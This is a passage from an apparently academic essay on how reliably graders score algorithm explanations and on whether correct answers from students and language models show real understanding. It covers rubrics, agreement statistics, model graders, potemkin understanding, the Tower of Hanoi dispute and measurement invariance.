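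Chen and colleagues also asked 15 experienced instructors and teaching assistants who had never seen the rubric to rank answers from best to worst. The raters agreed with the rubric's order 65% of the time when two answers were one point apart, and about 80% of the time when they were two points apart. Among 452 students, scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.56 with scores for writing code.

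These answers needed only a sentence, though, and the question writers avoided tricks. A Level 4b answer is a paragraph or more, and the grader has to imagine how a particular beginner would read it. I would be surprised if graders of such answers matched 0.775 without more training, so it seems best to treat that figure as a target.

#### The SOLO taxonomy

Chen and colleagues had first tried a four-category rubric based on the SOLO (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome) taxonomy and found it too unreliable. For code, a prestructural answer shows no real knowledge of programming, a unistructural answer describes one part of the code, a multistructural answer describes it line by line, and a relational answer gives the purpose of the whole.

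In *Reliably Classifying Novice Programmer Exam Responses using the SOLO Taxonomy*, Clear, Whalley and colleagues (2008) tested how consistently three raters applied these categories to 14 students' answers to three exam questions. Kendall's W measures how similarly several people rank the same things, from 0 to 1. It was 0.96 for code that adds up a list, 0.55 for code that prints a square of stars, and 0.61 for a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range.

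Three raters who ranked answers at random would average a W of 0.33, so the last two values show less agreement than they seem to. A W of 0.55 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.33 between two raters' rankings, and 0.61 to about 0.41. All three raters agreed on 8 of 13 answers about adding up a list, but on none of the 10 about binary search, the question most like those on the five-level scale. One student described the search as a loop that continues until it matches a value and called it "basically a way of sorting". One rater classed this answer as relational, another as relational with a minor error, and the third couldn't decide between a minor error and a mistaken guess.

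These figures are very uncertain because there were only 14 students, and the raters used a loose set of categories that let them give several codes to one answer. Clear and colleagues afterwards recommended seven categories and exactly one code per answer. They also ranked the categories for their analysis, placing a summary with a minor error above a correct line-by-line description. Experienced teachers disagree about whether that order is right.

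#### What instructors reward

Fowler, Chen and Zilles (2021) interviewed eleven specialists in teaching introductory programming for *How should we 'Explain in plain English'?* About half tried to grade how well the student understood the code. The rest graded how well the student communicated it, because they thought guessing at understanding was too difficult or too open to bias.

One question showed code that finds the position of the smallest number in a list. One student wrote that it returns the smallest index, instead of the index of the smallest number. Another correctly described every line but didn't say what the code was for. One instructor gave the first answer no marks and the second full marks. Another gave the first 25% and the second no marks. The instructors wanted different things from the question, so more careful reading wouldn't have brought their marks closer. A rubric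 has to settle such disagreements before grading begins.

Reid and Vempala's three criteria settle some of them by giving separate marks for correctness and intuition. But they don't specify how many errors make an explanation incorrect, or whether an explanation that omits a step is wrong or just short. The specialists were usually more lenient about missing information than about false statements. That seems a reasonable rule for Level 4b too, if the rubric lists the steps that no explanation may omit.

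The interviews also show how a grader's idea of the author affects the grade. One student wrote that some code counts how many values in a list are equal to the "values in y", although y was a single number. Most instructors first thought the student had mistaken y for a list. Some then considered that English might be the student's second language and became more generous. A grader who knew a language model had written the same phrase would not have this reason to be generous. Graders' knowledge of common student mistakes may also mislead them when they grade models, which can make different mistakes.

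### Agreement about the level of a question

The people who assign questions to levels also have to agree, for example on whether a question belongs at Level 3 or Level 4b. Coleman reviewed 21 studies in which people applied Bloom's taxonomy, SOLO or similar schemes to questions, curricula and students' work. Most found moderate to high agreement, but many didn't say how they had calculated it. Coleman also notes that studies with poor agreement are less likely to be published.

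The exceptions are worrying for anyone who wants to build a large test. In one study, 21 pharmacy lecturers classified six questions, each written to exemplify a particular level of Bloom's taxonomy, and their alpha was only 0.25. In another, four teachers classified 35 mathematics objectives twice, months apart. Their kappa was 0.15 the first time and 0.24 the second, and on average a teacher repeated their earlier classification only 25% of the time. Four assessment experts did better, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.41.

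The five-level scale has more specific definitions than Bloom's taxonomy, so people might agree more often on which level a question belongs to. Three people who know the definitions could check this in an afternoon by classifying 100 unlabeled questions, and any question they disagree on could be dropped from the test.

### When the answers hardly differ

Graders can agree far less about language models' answers than about students' code explanations. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025), five finance experts rated 1,050 answers from five models to questions about large technology companies' annual reports. They used a scale of 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy. Alpha ranged from −0.07 to 0.13, and the intraclass correlations were just as low. Even on factual accuracy, which should depend least on taste,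 agreement never rose above 0.10.

At an intraclass correlation of 0.10, even the average of five raters would have a reliability of only about 0.36. But the models' overall averages all lay between 3.92 and 4.08. If most answers deserved a 4, the experts may have been disagreeing about small differences, and no coefficient that depends on variation between answers could have been high. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the graders were poor or the answers were nearly equal in quality. Including some deliberately bad answers would have helped, because agreement on those would have shown that the experts could recognize a serious problem.

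Mohsin sensibly treats the differences between models as tendencies. Anyone applying the five-level scale to today's leading models would face the same problem at Level 4b, and a ranking based on hundredths of a point would mean little.

### Language models as graders

Double grading takes a lot of time, which is a reason to have a language model do it. There is good evidence that models can apply written instructions about as consistently as people do. Nakamura and colleagues repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 13 models and three human coders on 100 texts per study. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average alpha between people was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha with people between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, alpha fell to 0.28 between people and to 0.29–0.44 between those models and people.

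People and models also had trouble with the same texts. On the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched a human coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, and on about 66% when they didn't. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from ambiguous texts or instructions. After the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases for one task, alpha between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small older models did worse with the longer instructions.

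A better rubric may therefore do more for the five-level scale than better graders would. But the human coders had no training and didn't discuss difficult cases, so matching them is a lower standard than matching a trained team. The tasks were also yes-or-no classifications of political texts, and deciding whether a speech is about taxes is easier than finding a false step in a mathematical explanation.

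Kumar and colleagues found something similar with ratings on 3-, 5- and 7-point scales. The median weighted kappa between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, was 0.60, about the same as between experts. The model also tended to agree less with the experts where they disagreed among themselves.

#### Hiding a model among human graders

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different test. The test replaces one rater in a human group with a model and recalculates alpha, repeating this for each rater in turn and on many random resamples of the items. The model counts as a substitute for a human rater if alpha stays within a margin based on the normal difference between two groups of people.

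GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, passed this test on film ratings but failed it on judging whether political statements were true. For films, alpha was 0.199 both with people only and with the model. For political statements, it was 0.098 with people only and 0.100 with the model, which failed because the results varied too much for so small a margin. Replacing a person with random answers only lowered alpha to 0.164 for films and 0.090 for statements. The method's weakness is that when raters barely agree, a model can easily replace one of them without changing alpha much, especially in a large group, where each rater has less effect.

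The method would be more informative for a small team of trained graders with an alpha near 0.80, because one bad substitute among four would noticeably lower the alpha. He and colleagues recommend at least four human raters and 80 items, which is feasible for Level 4b.

#### A taste for machine text

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarizes evidence that models used as graders prefer their own answers, those of models from the same family, and those of models that behave similarly. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that bias is hard to establish, since a model may rate its own text higher because the text is better. Some researchers have therefore used tasks with checkable answers, where they can tell whether the preferred answer is correct.

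The evidence that models prefer their own text is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined which models' texts other models selected. It found that the models shared a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

For a scale that compares people with machines, a preference for machine-written text shared by all models would be worse than each model's preference for its own answers. A researcher can avoid self-preference by having one company's model grade another's, but changing the grader won't remove a shared preference, which would put every student at a disadvantage. Model judges also tend to favor longer answers, which puts students at a further disadvantage when they are in a hurry and write short ones.

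*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labeling an answer as the model judge's own or as someone else's can bias its judgment in both directions. Removing the labels is easy, but the style may still reveal the author.

### Agreement without correctness

Graders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose an explanation of Euclid's algorithm claims that every division at least halves the smaller number. This is false, because dividing 55 by 34 leaves 21, which is more than half of 34. But two divisions in a row always at least halve the smaller number, so two graders who half-remember the textbook argument may both accept the claim. A language model that learned from the same textbooks may accept it too, and adding it as a third grader would only make the mistake look better supported.

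If two graders each wrongly pass or fail 10% of answers, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of answers. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every answer, although each is still wrong on 10%. High agreement therefore rules out a lot of random error, but not errors that graders share. Marston and colleagues make the same point about assigning codes to interviews, where people with the same blind spots can apply the wrong codes very consistently.

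Marston and colleagues therefore examined the kinds of mistakes as well as alpha. They compared 46 models with experienced human coders on 150 synthetic interviews about the needs of people in refugee camps. Several models matched the coders' overall reliability, but models differed in how well they recognized needs expressed only indirectly. An overall coefficient would hide this difference because most needs are stated plainly. In algorithm explanations, the corresponding danger is a subtle false step in otherwise fluent text, the kind of error that GPT models made in the first trial.

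Low agreement doesn't prove that a grader is wrong, either. If two graders miss the error about halving and a third catches it, the third has the lowest agreement. So the grading also needs answers whose quality is known in advance. A mathematician could write 40 explanations with one planted error each and 40 similar ones without errors. A grader who catches 36 of the 40 errors has a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% interval from about 77% to 96%. Unlike alpha, this rate would measure how well the grader recognizes wrong explanations.

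### A grading protocol

The researchers should first write a rubric for each question that lists the ideas a full answer needs, the common errors and how serious they are, and what the intended reader already knows. For the tile explanation, they would have to state whether a correct picture of the greatest common divisor earns any marks when the procedure is missing. Each of the three criteria should have its own score, with at least two sample answers for each possible score, some by students and some by models.

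Training can follow the three steps that Chen and colleagues used. New graders first study the rubric with examples. They then score a dozen answers that experienced graders have already scored, and receive feedback. Finally, they do the same with a new set. The graders should also discuss each new question before scoring it, to avoid the kind of misunderstanding that produced the negative alpha.

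Next, an assistant removes names and formatting and mixes the answers from people and models in random order. After scoring each answer, the grader guesses whether a person or a model wrote it. If half of 200 answers come from models, a grader who cannot tell them apart will usually guess right 43% to 57% of the time. A grader who guesses right 80% of the time can often tell who wrote an answer, so the grading was not blind, and the researchers should report this with the scores.

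Two graders then score every answer independently. If they agree on all three criteria, the score stands. Otherwise, a third grader scores the answer without seeing the first two scores, and the three discuss any case that remains unclear. The third grader should also receive a random tenth of the answers on which the first two agreed, in case both made the same mistake. If the first two disagree on a quarter of 1,600 answers, the third grader would have 400 disputed answers and 120 others to score, which would take about 17 hours at two minutes each. The planted errors go into the same pile, unmarked.

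The researchers calculate the coefficients from the independent scores, before any discussion, because discussion is meant to produce agreement. They should report percentage agreement, alpha for each criterion and for the total, and the full table of scores for Levels 4b and 5b separately. They should also separate people's answers from models' answers, because the combined alpha could look acceptable even if graders agreed only that models write better than students and couldn't rank the answers within either group.

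Each alpha needs an interval. A simple way to get one is to draw test-takers at random with replacement, recalculate alpha, repeat this a thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. These intervals can be very wide. In the example with 50 answers, a rough interval for the kappa of 0.33 runs from −0.17 to 0.83, and for the kappa of 0.76 from 0.58 to 0.94. Estimating kappa to within 0.1 either way would take about 160 answers if half of them pass and about 1,250 if 90% do.

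A reasonable rule would be to publish individual results at a level only if the lower end of that level's interval for alpha is above 0.667. Any threshold is arbitrary, but fixing one in advance prevents the researchers from choosing a more convenient one later. If alpha is too low, they should revise the rubric and test it on new answers, because graders will remember the old ones.

A language model could serve as an additional grader once it has passed the test with planted errors and agrees with trained people about as well as they agree with each other, on both students' and models' answers. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and sending people the texts on which the models disagree, which would make good use of the third grader's time. People should still make the final decision at Levels 4b and 5b when students and models are compared. The researchers should record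 the exact version of any model grader and repeat the checks whenever it changes.

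## Experiments on whether right answers show understanding

A grader can confirm that an explanation of Euclid's algorithm is correct, but not that its author can use the algorithm. We usually assume that students can, because a student who clearly explains why the remainders keep shrinking can nearly always compute GCD(462, 946) too. Researchers have tested whether the same holds for language models by fixing one thing, such as a correct definition or a known procedure, and varying what the model has to do with it.

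### Potemkins and keystones

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining that exams work for people, despite containing a tiny fraction of the possible questions, because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single example exposes the mistake.

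A keystone is a smallest set of questions that only a person who understands the concept could get entirely right. More formally, an interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions is a keystone if no other interpretation that people actually hold agrees with f* on all of those questions.

Suppose each student uses one of four rules for finding the greatest common divisor. One rule is correct, and the others give the smallest common prime factor, the largest common prime factor, or the product of the common prime factors, each used once. GCD(24, 15) is useless as a keystone because all four rules give 3. GCD(72, 108) is enough on its own to tell the rules apart, since they give 36, 2, 3 and 6.

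Suppose a model gets every pair below 1,000 right and most larger pairs wrong. No student makes errors in that pattern, so a teacher has no reason to test for it, and the model passes the keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. A keystone written for people is valid for models only if models misunderstand in the ways people do. This is one form of the requirement that psychometricians call measurement invariance.

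To test whether right answers show understanding, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 from literature, 9 from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The definitions served as the keystone, or initial test of understanding, and 94.2% of them were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Failure rate after a correct definition |
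|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 |
| Generating | Write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 |
| Editing | Complete a haiku with a missing part | 0.40 |

The first figure, 0.55, is double the actual error rate, so about 27% of the answers were wrong. The researchers doubled it because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, and they wanted guessing to equal 1. The other two rates are ordinary percentages. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

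#### Letting models grade themselves

The second procedure needs no human graders. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. If the answer is right, the model writes and answers five related questions, then grades each answer in a separate prompt. It also writes slightly wrong answers and grades those, so that approving every answer doesn't help.

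One Claude model, for example, correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is mistaken, and nobody has to determine which. The procedure misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and approves it, so Mancoridis and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound. The average was 0.62, again doubled, so about 31% of the grades were not what they should have been.

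They also tested coherence more directly, by asking models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later to classify it. On this test, 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03. The last two are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

Across the nine models that took both tests, the scores correlate at about −0.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result on the self-grading procedure and nearly the worst on the coherence test. If both tests measured how well models understand concepts, models that did well on one should do well on the other. Nine models are too few to show that the relationship is really negative, but the results don't support the idea that the two tests measure the same thing.

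#### Objections

One objection is that a definition is a poor keystone even for people, because students often memorize definitions. Perrenet and Kaasenbrood interviewed students about their questionnaire answers for this reason. To address this objection, Mancoridis and colleagues simulated stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that they helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right, which a model with 90% accuracy would do 35% of the time.

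The tasks were also difficult for reasons that have little to do with the concepts. A literary example might have to concern friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". In game theory, models had to build a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, in which no player can do better without another doing worse. Many students who know the definition would make mistakes on this task. For the biases, the right classification of a Reddit post was the majority view of three psychologists, and a sensible reader might agree with the minority.

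To show that the tasks weren't too hard, the researchers published examples of failures that no person who understood the concept would make. These examples are persuasive, but they don't measure how often people fail the tasks. Most of the models' 40% failure rate on generation tasks is peculiar to models if students who define a concept correctly fail 10% of them, but hardly any of it is if those students fail 35%.

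The formal definition is also too strict, because a single wrong label makes an interpretation differ from f*. By that standard, a mathematician who misreads one number in a thousand has potemkin understanding. A failure would be a potemkin rather than a slip if it persisted when one asked again with different numbers.

The models are also old. The newest, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, date from January 2025, and no retest on models from 2026 seems to have been published, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models perform. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on these rates, and neither does the experiment's design, which anyone could repeat on Euclid's algorithm.

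### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Algorithms allow a cleaner test, because a program can check every step. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A player must move a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

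The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The player has to move the n − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc, then move the n − 1 discs back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one: 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on.

The models did well on small stacks but began to fail at seven or eight discs. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less working instead of more. The researchers then put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but accuracy did not improve. The researchers saw this as a sign that the models are limited in following logical steps.

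#### What a small error rate does

Accuracy can fall sharply at eight discs even if the model is as reliable on each move as it was with fewer discs. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, and never corrects a mistake.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
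| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

One result fits this explanation well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it should solve about 3% of the nine-disc puzzles, and its performance did collapse at nine discs.

A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with 10, although the same method solves both. Shojaee and colleagues also switched off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and it still failed at eight discs. This shows that random word choice isn't the main cause, but a model without randomness can still make mistakes, and will repeat the same ones every time.

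*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates planning, knowledge and execution, and argues that models still make mistakes over many steps even when the plan and the knowledge are perfect. *LEAD* (2026) similarly attributes many failures on long tasks to execution. On this view, giving the models the algorithm didn't help because they already knew it.

An even longer run supports this. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gave each step to a separate model call and had several calls vote on it. It completed more than a million steps, about the number twenty discs require, without a mistake. If each attempt at a move is independently wrong 0.5% of the time, a majority of seven attempts is wrong about twice in 100 million moves. However, this result shows the reliability of the whole system. A model that needs six other calls to check its work is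 less reliable than one that doesn't, which may matter to a user.

#### Output length and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the Apple test measured how much models were able or willing to write. Writing out a move takes about ten tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 12 discs. But eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

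Shojaee and colleagues reply in a revised version that the first wrong move usually comes early, typically within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves with ten discs. A model that merely stopped writing early would have produced a correct but incomplete list. This seems a good answer for the solutions that contained a wrong move, but not for any that the model itself cut short.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still struggled at around eight discs, so output length can't be the only problem. But the experiment doesn't rule out accumulating errors, because all 255 moves of the eight-disc puzzle still had to be right. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four discs on and often moving discs back and forth legally without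 ever finishing.

The criticism of another puzzle, River Crossing, was more damaging. Actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat for three, this is impossible for six or more pairs. The original test included such cases and scored every answer as a failure, so a model that correctly reported that no solution existed would have got zero. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these cases. They point out that most models failed from three pairs on, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

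Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs is a bad measure of difficulty because the size of the boat changes how much thought the puzzle takes. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one can return, repeatedly, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings but hardly any thought. With a boat for three, the pairs have to split up, and most ways of splitting them break the rule.

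#### Tracing or programming

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran only a few trials. He takes this as evidence that the models understand the solution and that the original test measured their ability to type out a long answer.

On the five-level scale, the Apple researchers tested Level 2 and Lawsen tested Level 3. Neither test is enough alone, because a model can fail at Level 2 by making one slip in 255 moves, and it can write the program at Level 3 because the program is in many textbooks. Requiring both, as Reid and Vempala's definition of Level 3 does, seems right if the trace is short enough for a careful person to complete without a slip.

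The scale should also record where a trace first goes wrong, instead of giving zero for any mistake. Two models that both fail at ten discs may have made their first mistakes at very different points, one at move 12 and the other at move 900. The impossible River Crossing puzzles show why people who write Level 4a questions need to know in advance which ones have no solution.

### Rules that a model has to follow exactly

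He, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the task more systematically in *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* Their benchmark, DSR-Bench, tests models on data structures, which are ways of organizing information so that a program can find and change it. A program generates and grades its 4,140 problems, which cover 20 structures. Each prompt states the rules, so scores depend mostly on how well a model applies them rather than on whether it remembers them.

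GPT-5, released in August 2025 and the newest of the 13 models tested, had the best average scores, 0.79 on the main problems and 0.46 on the hardest set. The differences between tasks matter more than these averages. GPT-5 scored 1.00 on queues, where the first item to arrive is the first to leave, but only 0.52 on priority queues, where each item's priority also affects when it leaves. These scores may understate what the model could do, because it was tested at medium reasoning effort and the prompts asked for answers within a set number of tokens.

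A smaller experiment changed only the rule for breaking ties between items in a data structure called a k-d heap. The prompt stated the rule each time. When the researchers replaced the usual rule with a less common one, o4-mini's score dropped by more than 0.40 because it kept applying the usual rule. Someone who saw only the first version would have concluded that the model was following the prompt, when it was at least partly following a habit that happened to match it.

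Another comparison described the same structures in everyday language. A queue, for example, became a line that children join for ice cream, with the vendor serving from the front. Models generally did worse on these stories than on the formal versions. Some errors came from missing that a child who "was served and happily walked away" has left the queue.

The researchers also asked six models to write code and then work through it themselves, which made almost no difference to their scores. When a computer ran the code instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0.42 to 0.74, and two other models gained at least as much. This matches Reid and Vempala's trial, where GPT was better at writing code than at running the algorithm by hand. The other three models gained 0.07 or less, and two of them, whose code was often wrong, stayed below 0.60.

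He, Li and colleagues don't claim to separate true reasoning from pattern matching, a distinction they consider poorly defined. They describe the ability to carry out such operations as necessary but not sufficient for algorithmic reasoning. Because the problems are new and random, a model can't have seen the exact questions, which would be one form of contamination, but it may have read about the structures.

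### Looking inside the model

In all of these experiments, researchers infer a model's process from its answers. Interpretability researchers try to observe that process by studying the numbers the model computes between reading a question and writing a reply.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these give 95, since only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

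This is direct evidence about response processes, and it shows that a model can correctly describe a method that is not the one it used. This matters most for explanations that come after an answer, because the written steps may have contributed nothing to it. If a model writes out the divisions for 948 and 462 before it gives the result, each line is part of the input for the next, so the written steps can contribute to the result.

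People misreport their methods too. In a 1970s study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Most preferred pairs further to the right, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked. If giving a false account of its own thinking is enough to disqualify a model, the same standard disqualifies people.

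Under a functional definition, the tracing result doesn't count against the model, because the sum and the description of the schoolbook method are both right. The result can suggest better questions, though. A student who forgets to carry will say 85, while a model whose estimate is off might say 85 or 105. Answers that are too large by exactly ten would therefore point to estimation, without anyone inspecting the model's internals.

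#### Bloom's levels in the activations

Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, looked for levels of thinking inside four small open models. They used 1,128 exam and course questions, 188 for each of the six levels in the revised Bloom's taxonomy. They recorded each model's internal activations at the last word of each question, before the model had written anything, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the question's level from those activations.

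The probes were right about 90% of the time, where guessing would give 17%. Most mistakes confused neighboring levels. But a classifier given only the words of the questions got 73%, since questions that begin with "define" and "design" tend to belong to different levels. That makes the probes' accuracy weaker evidence for a scale of understanding. The remaining 17 points might reflect something beyond wording, or only that a language model captures wording better than a word count does.

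The probe identifies the level of the question, not the depth of the answer. A school secretary could sort exam questions into "recall" and "analyze" without being able to answer any of them. Raimondi and Gabbrielli also pushed one model's activations toward the highest level. The probe's predictions rose by about one to one and a half levels, and the text sometimes became more analytical, but a stronger push reduced it to repeated words. They acknowledge that the higher predictions don't show that the output involves higher-level reasoning.

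For the five-level scale, a probe would be more useful if it tracked the model's activations during a computation. Researchers could test whether they can read the current remainder from the activations as a model computes GCD(1008, 468), and then change that remainder from 72 to 60 inside the model. If the model then used 60 in the next division, it would be computing with the remainder, which would be good evidence for Level 2, at least for that model and algorithm.

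### Pairs of questions

Most users of a scale can't look inside a model, but they can ask a second question to test whether its first answer showed understanding. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, propose separating understanding, in Bloom's sense of explaining and classifying, from applying. They recommend test questions that change a familiar rule, such as addition in base 9. They argue that language models without tools don't reach the level of applying, but much of their evidence comes from models of 2024 or earlier, so their method seems more useful than their conclusion.

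Euclid's algorithm has a convenient variant. Instead of taking the largest multiple that fits, take the nearest multiple, above or below, and continue with the distance to it:

- 34 = 2 × 21 − 8
- 21 = 3 × 8 − 3
- 8 = 3 × 3 − 1
- 3 = 3 × 1 + 0

The answer is still 1, but it takes four divisions instead of seven. A test-taker that has memorized the Fibonacci pattern will write 13 as the first remainder instead of 8. The standard answer about the worst case is also wrong for the variant. Consecutive Fibonacci numbers are no longer the smallest pair that needs a given number of divisions, because 29 and 12 are both smaller and also need four.

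The following pairs target the weaknesses that the experiments found.

| Weakness | Levels at risk | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains but can't apply | 4b | Explain Euclid's algorithm to a beginner | Find the first wrong line in a beginner's calculation |
| Recites a standard explanation | 5b | Explain why consecutive Fibonacci numbers are the worst case | Are they still the worst case with nearest multiples? |
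| Writes code but can't trace it | 3 | Write the function | List every remainder it produces for 4088 and 1241, without running it |
| Falls back on the usual rule | 2 and 5a | Trace 34 and 21 | Trace them again with nearest multiples |
| Knows the formal version only | 1 | Find GCD(24, 15) | Find the largest square tile that covers a 24-by-15 floor without cutting |

The potemkin result threatens Levels 4b and 5b most, because a fluent explanation earns most of the marks there. Levels 1 and 2 are less exposed because their questions require doing something, but their scores can reflect the length of the task more than understanding. Level 4a is fairly well protected because the test-taker has to construct an example, though this protection fails if the question is as famous as the one about 55.

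Models should get the second question in a fresh chat. In the 2024 trial, they could see their earlier answers in the same survey, so a good explanation could have helped them with the next question, or a bad one could have misled them. For students, who can't forget what they wrote, putting other questions between the two would help.

To allow for slips, each explanation could come with five application questions, and a test-taker would need to get at least four right to pass. A test-taker that gets 95% of such questions right would pass about 98% of the time, and one that gets half of them right would pass about 19% of the time.

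The most informative result is the share of good explainers who fail to apply the algorithm, calculated separately for people and models. Suppose 80 of 100 students pass the explanation test and 8 of those 80 fail the application test, while a model passes the explanation test for 95 of 100 algorithms and fails the application test for 38 of those 95. The failure rates are 10% for the students and 40% for the model. A pass at Level 4b would then be decent evidence that a student can use an algorithm, but much weaker evidence that the model can.

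The opposite pattern, applying an algorithm without explaining it, is much weaker evidence of a lack of understanding, as the doctoral students' Ford-Fulkerson results in the first trial suggested.

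## Whether scores mean the same for people and models

A pass at Level 4b can be better evidence of understanding for a student than for a model. Psychometricians have worked on this problem for decades, mostly to find out whether tests are fair to different groups of people. Their methods compare many test-takers, so applying them to AI requires deciding what counts as a population of models.

### Equal scores and equal understanding

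A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the construct in the same way in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the formal definition:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ is the construct, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. Once we know how well a test-taker understands Euclid's algorithm, learning that it is a model should not change the score we expect. Groups can still have different averages on an invariant test, as when doctoral students outscore undergraduates because they understand more.

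For a single question, a simple model of the score is

X = α + λξ + ε

The loading λ is how much the expected score rises with each unit of understanding ξ, α is the expected score when ξ is 0, and ε is random error. Suppose students' explanation scores follow 0.6 + 0.5ξ on average, while models' scores follow 1.5 + 0.1ξ because nearly every model writes fluently. A score of 1.6 corresponds to an understanding of 2 for a student but only 1 for a model. Researchers estimate α and λ in each group and test whether they differ by more than chance would produce.

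Differential item functioning means that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Writing Euclid's algorithm as a function is a likely example, since that code may appear thousands of times in a model's training data. In a hypothetical test with this question and ten others, 55% of the students and 98% of the models who answer six of the other ten correctly also write a correct function. The odds of success are about 1.2 to 1 for these students and 49 to 1 for these models. On the Rasch model's scale, the question is about 3.7 units easier for models, so a model could answer it correctly with far less understanding than a student would need.

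Such a gap doesn't prove that the question is unfair, because the models' skill with code might be real understanding that the other ten questions miss. Reid and Vempala count writing the instructions as part of understanding an algorithm. To find out, researchers could have both people and models also code the much rarer version of Euclid's algorithm that uses nearest multiples. If the models' advantage disappears on that version, it came from familiarity with the common one.

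The method can't detect a bias that all the questions share. If every question is two units easier for models than for students with the same understanding, no question stands out, and the models look two units more able. Researchers can't distinguish this from a real advantage using the answers alone. They would need either some questions they have independent reasons to consider fair, or a practical task outside the test, such as finding bugs.

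They would also need many models. With 200 students and 20 models, the margin of error for the difference in a question's difficulty is at least 0.9 units, so only large biases would show up. With 100 models it would be about 0.5, provided the models were independent. But as Sühr and colleagues point out, many of the roughly 4,500 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, come from a few base models. A hundred of them may therefore provide much less information than a hundred unrelated students.

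### The dispute over human tests

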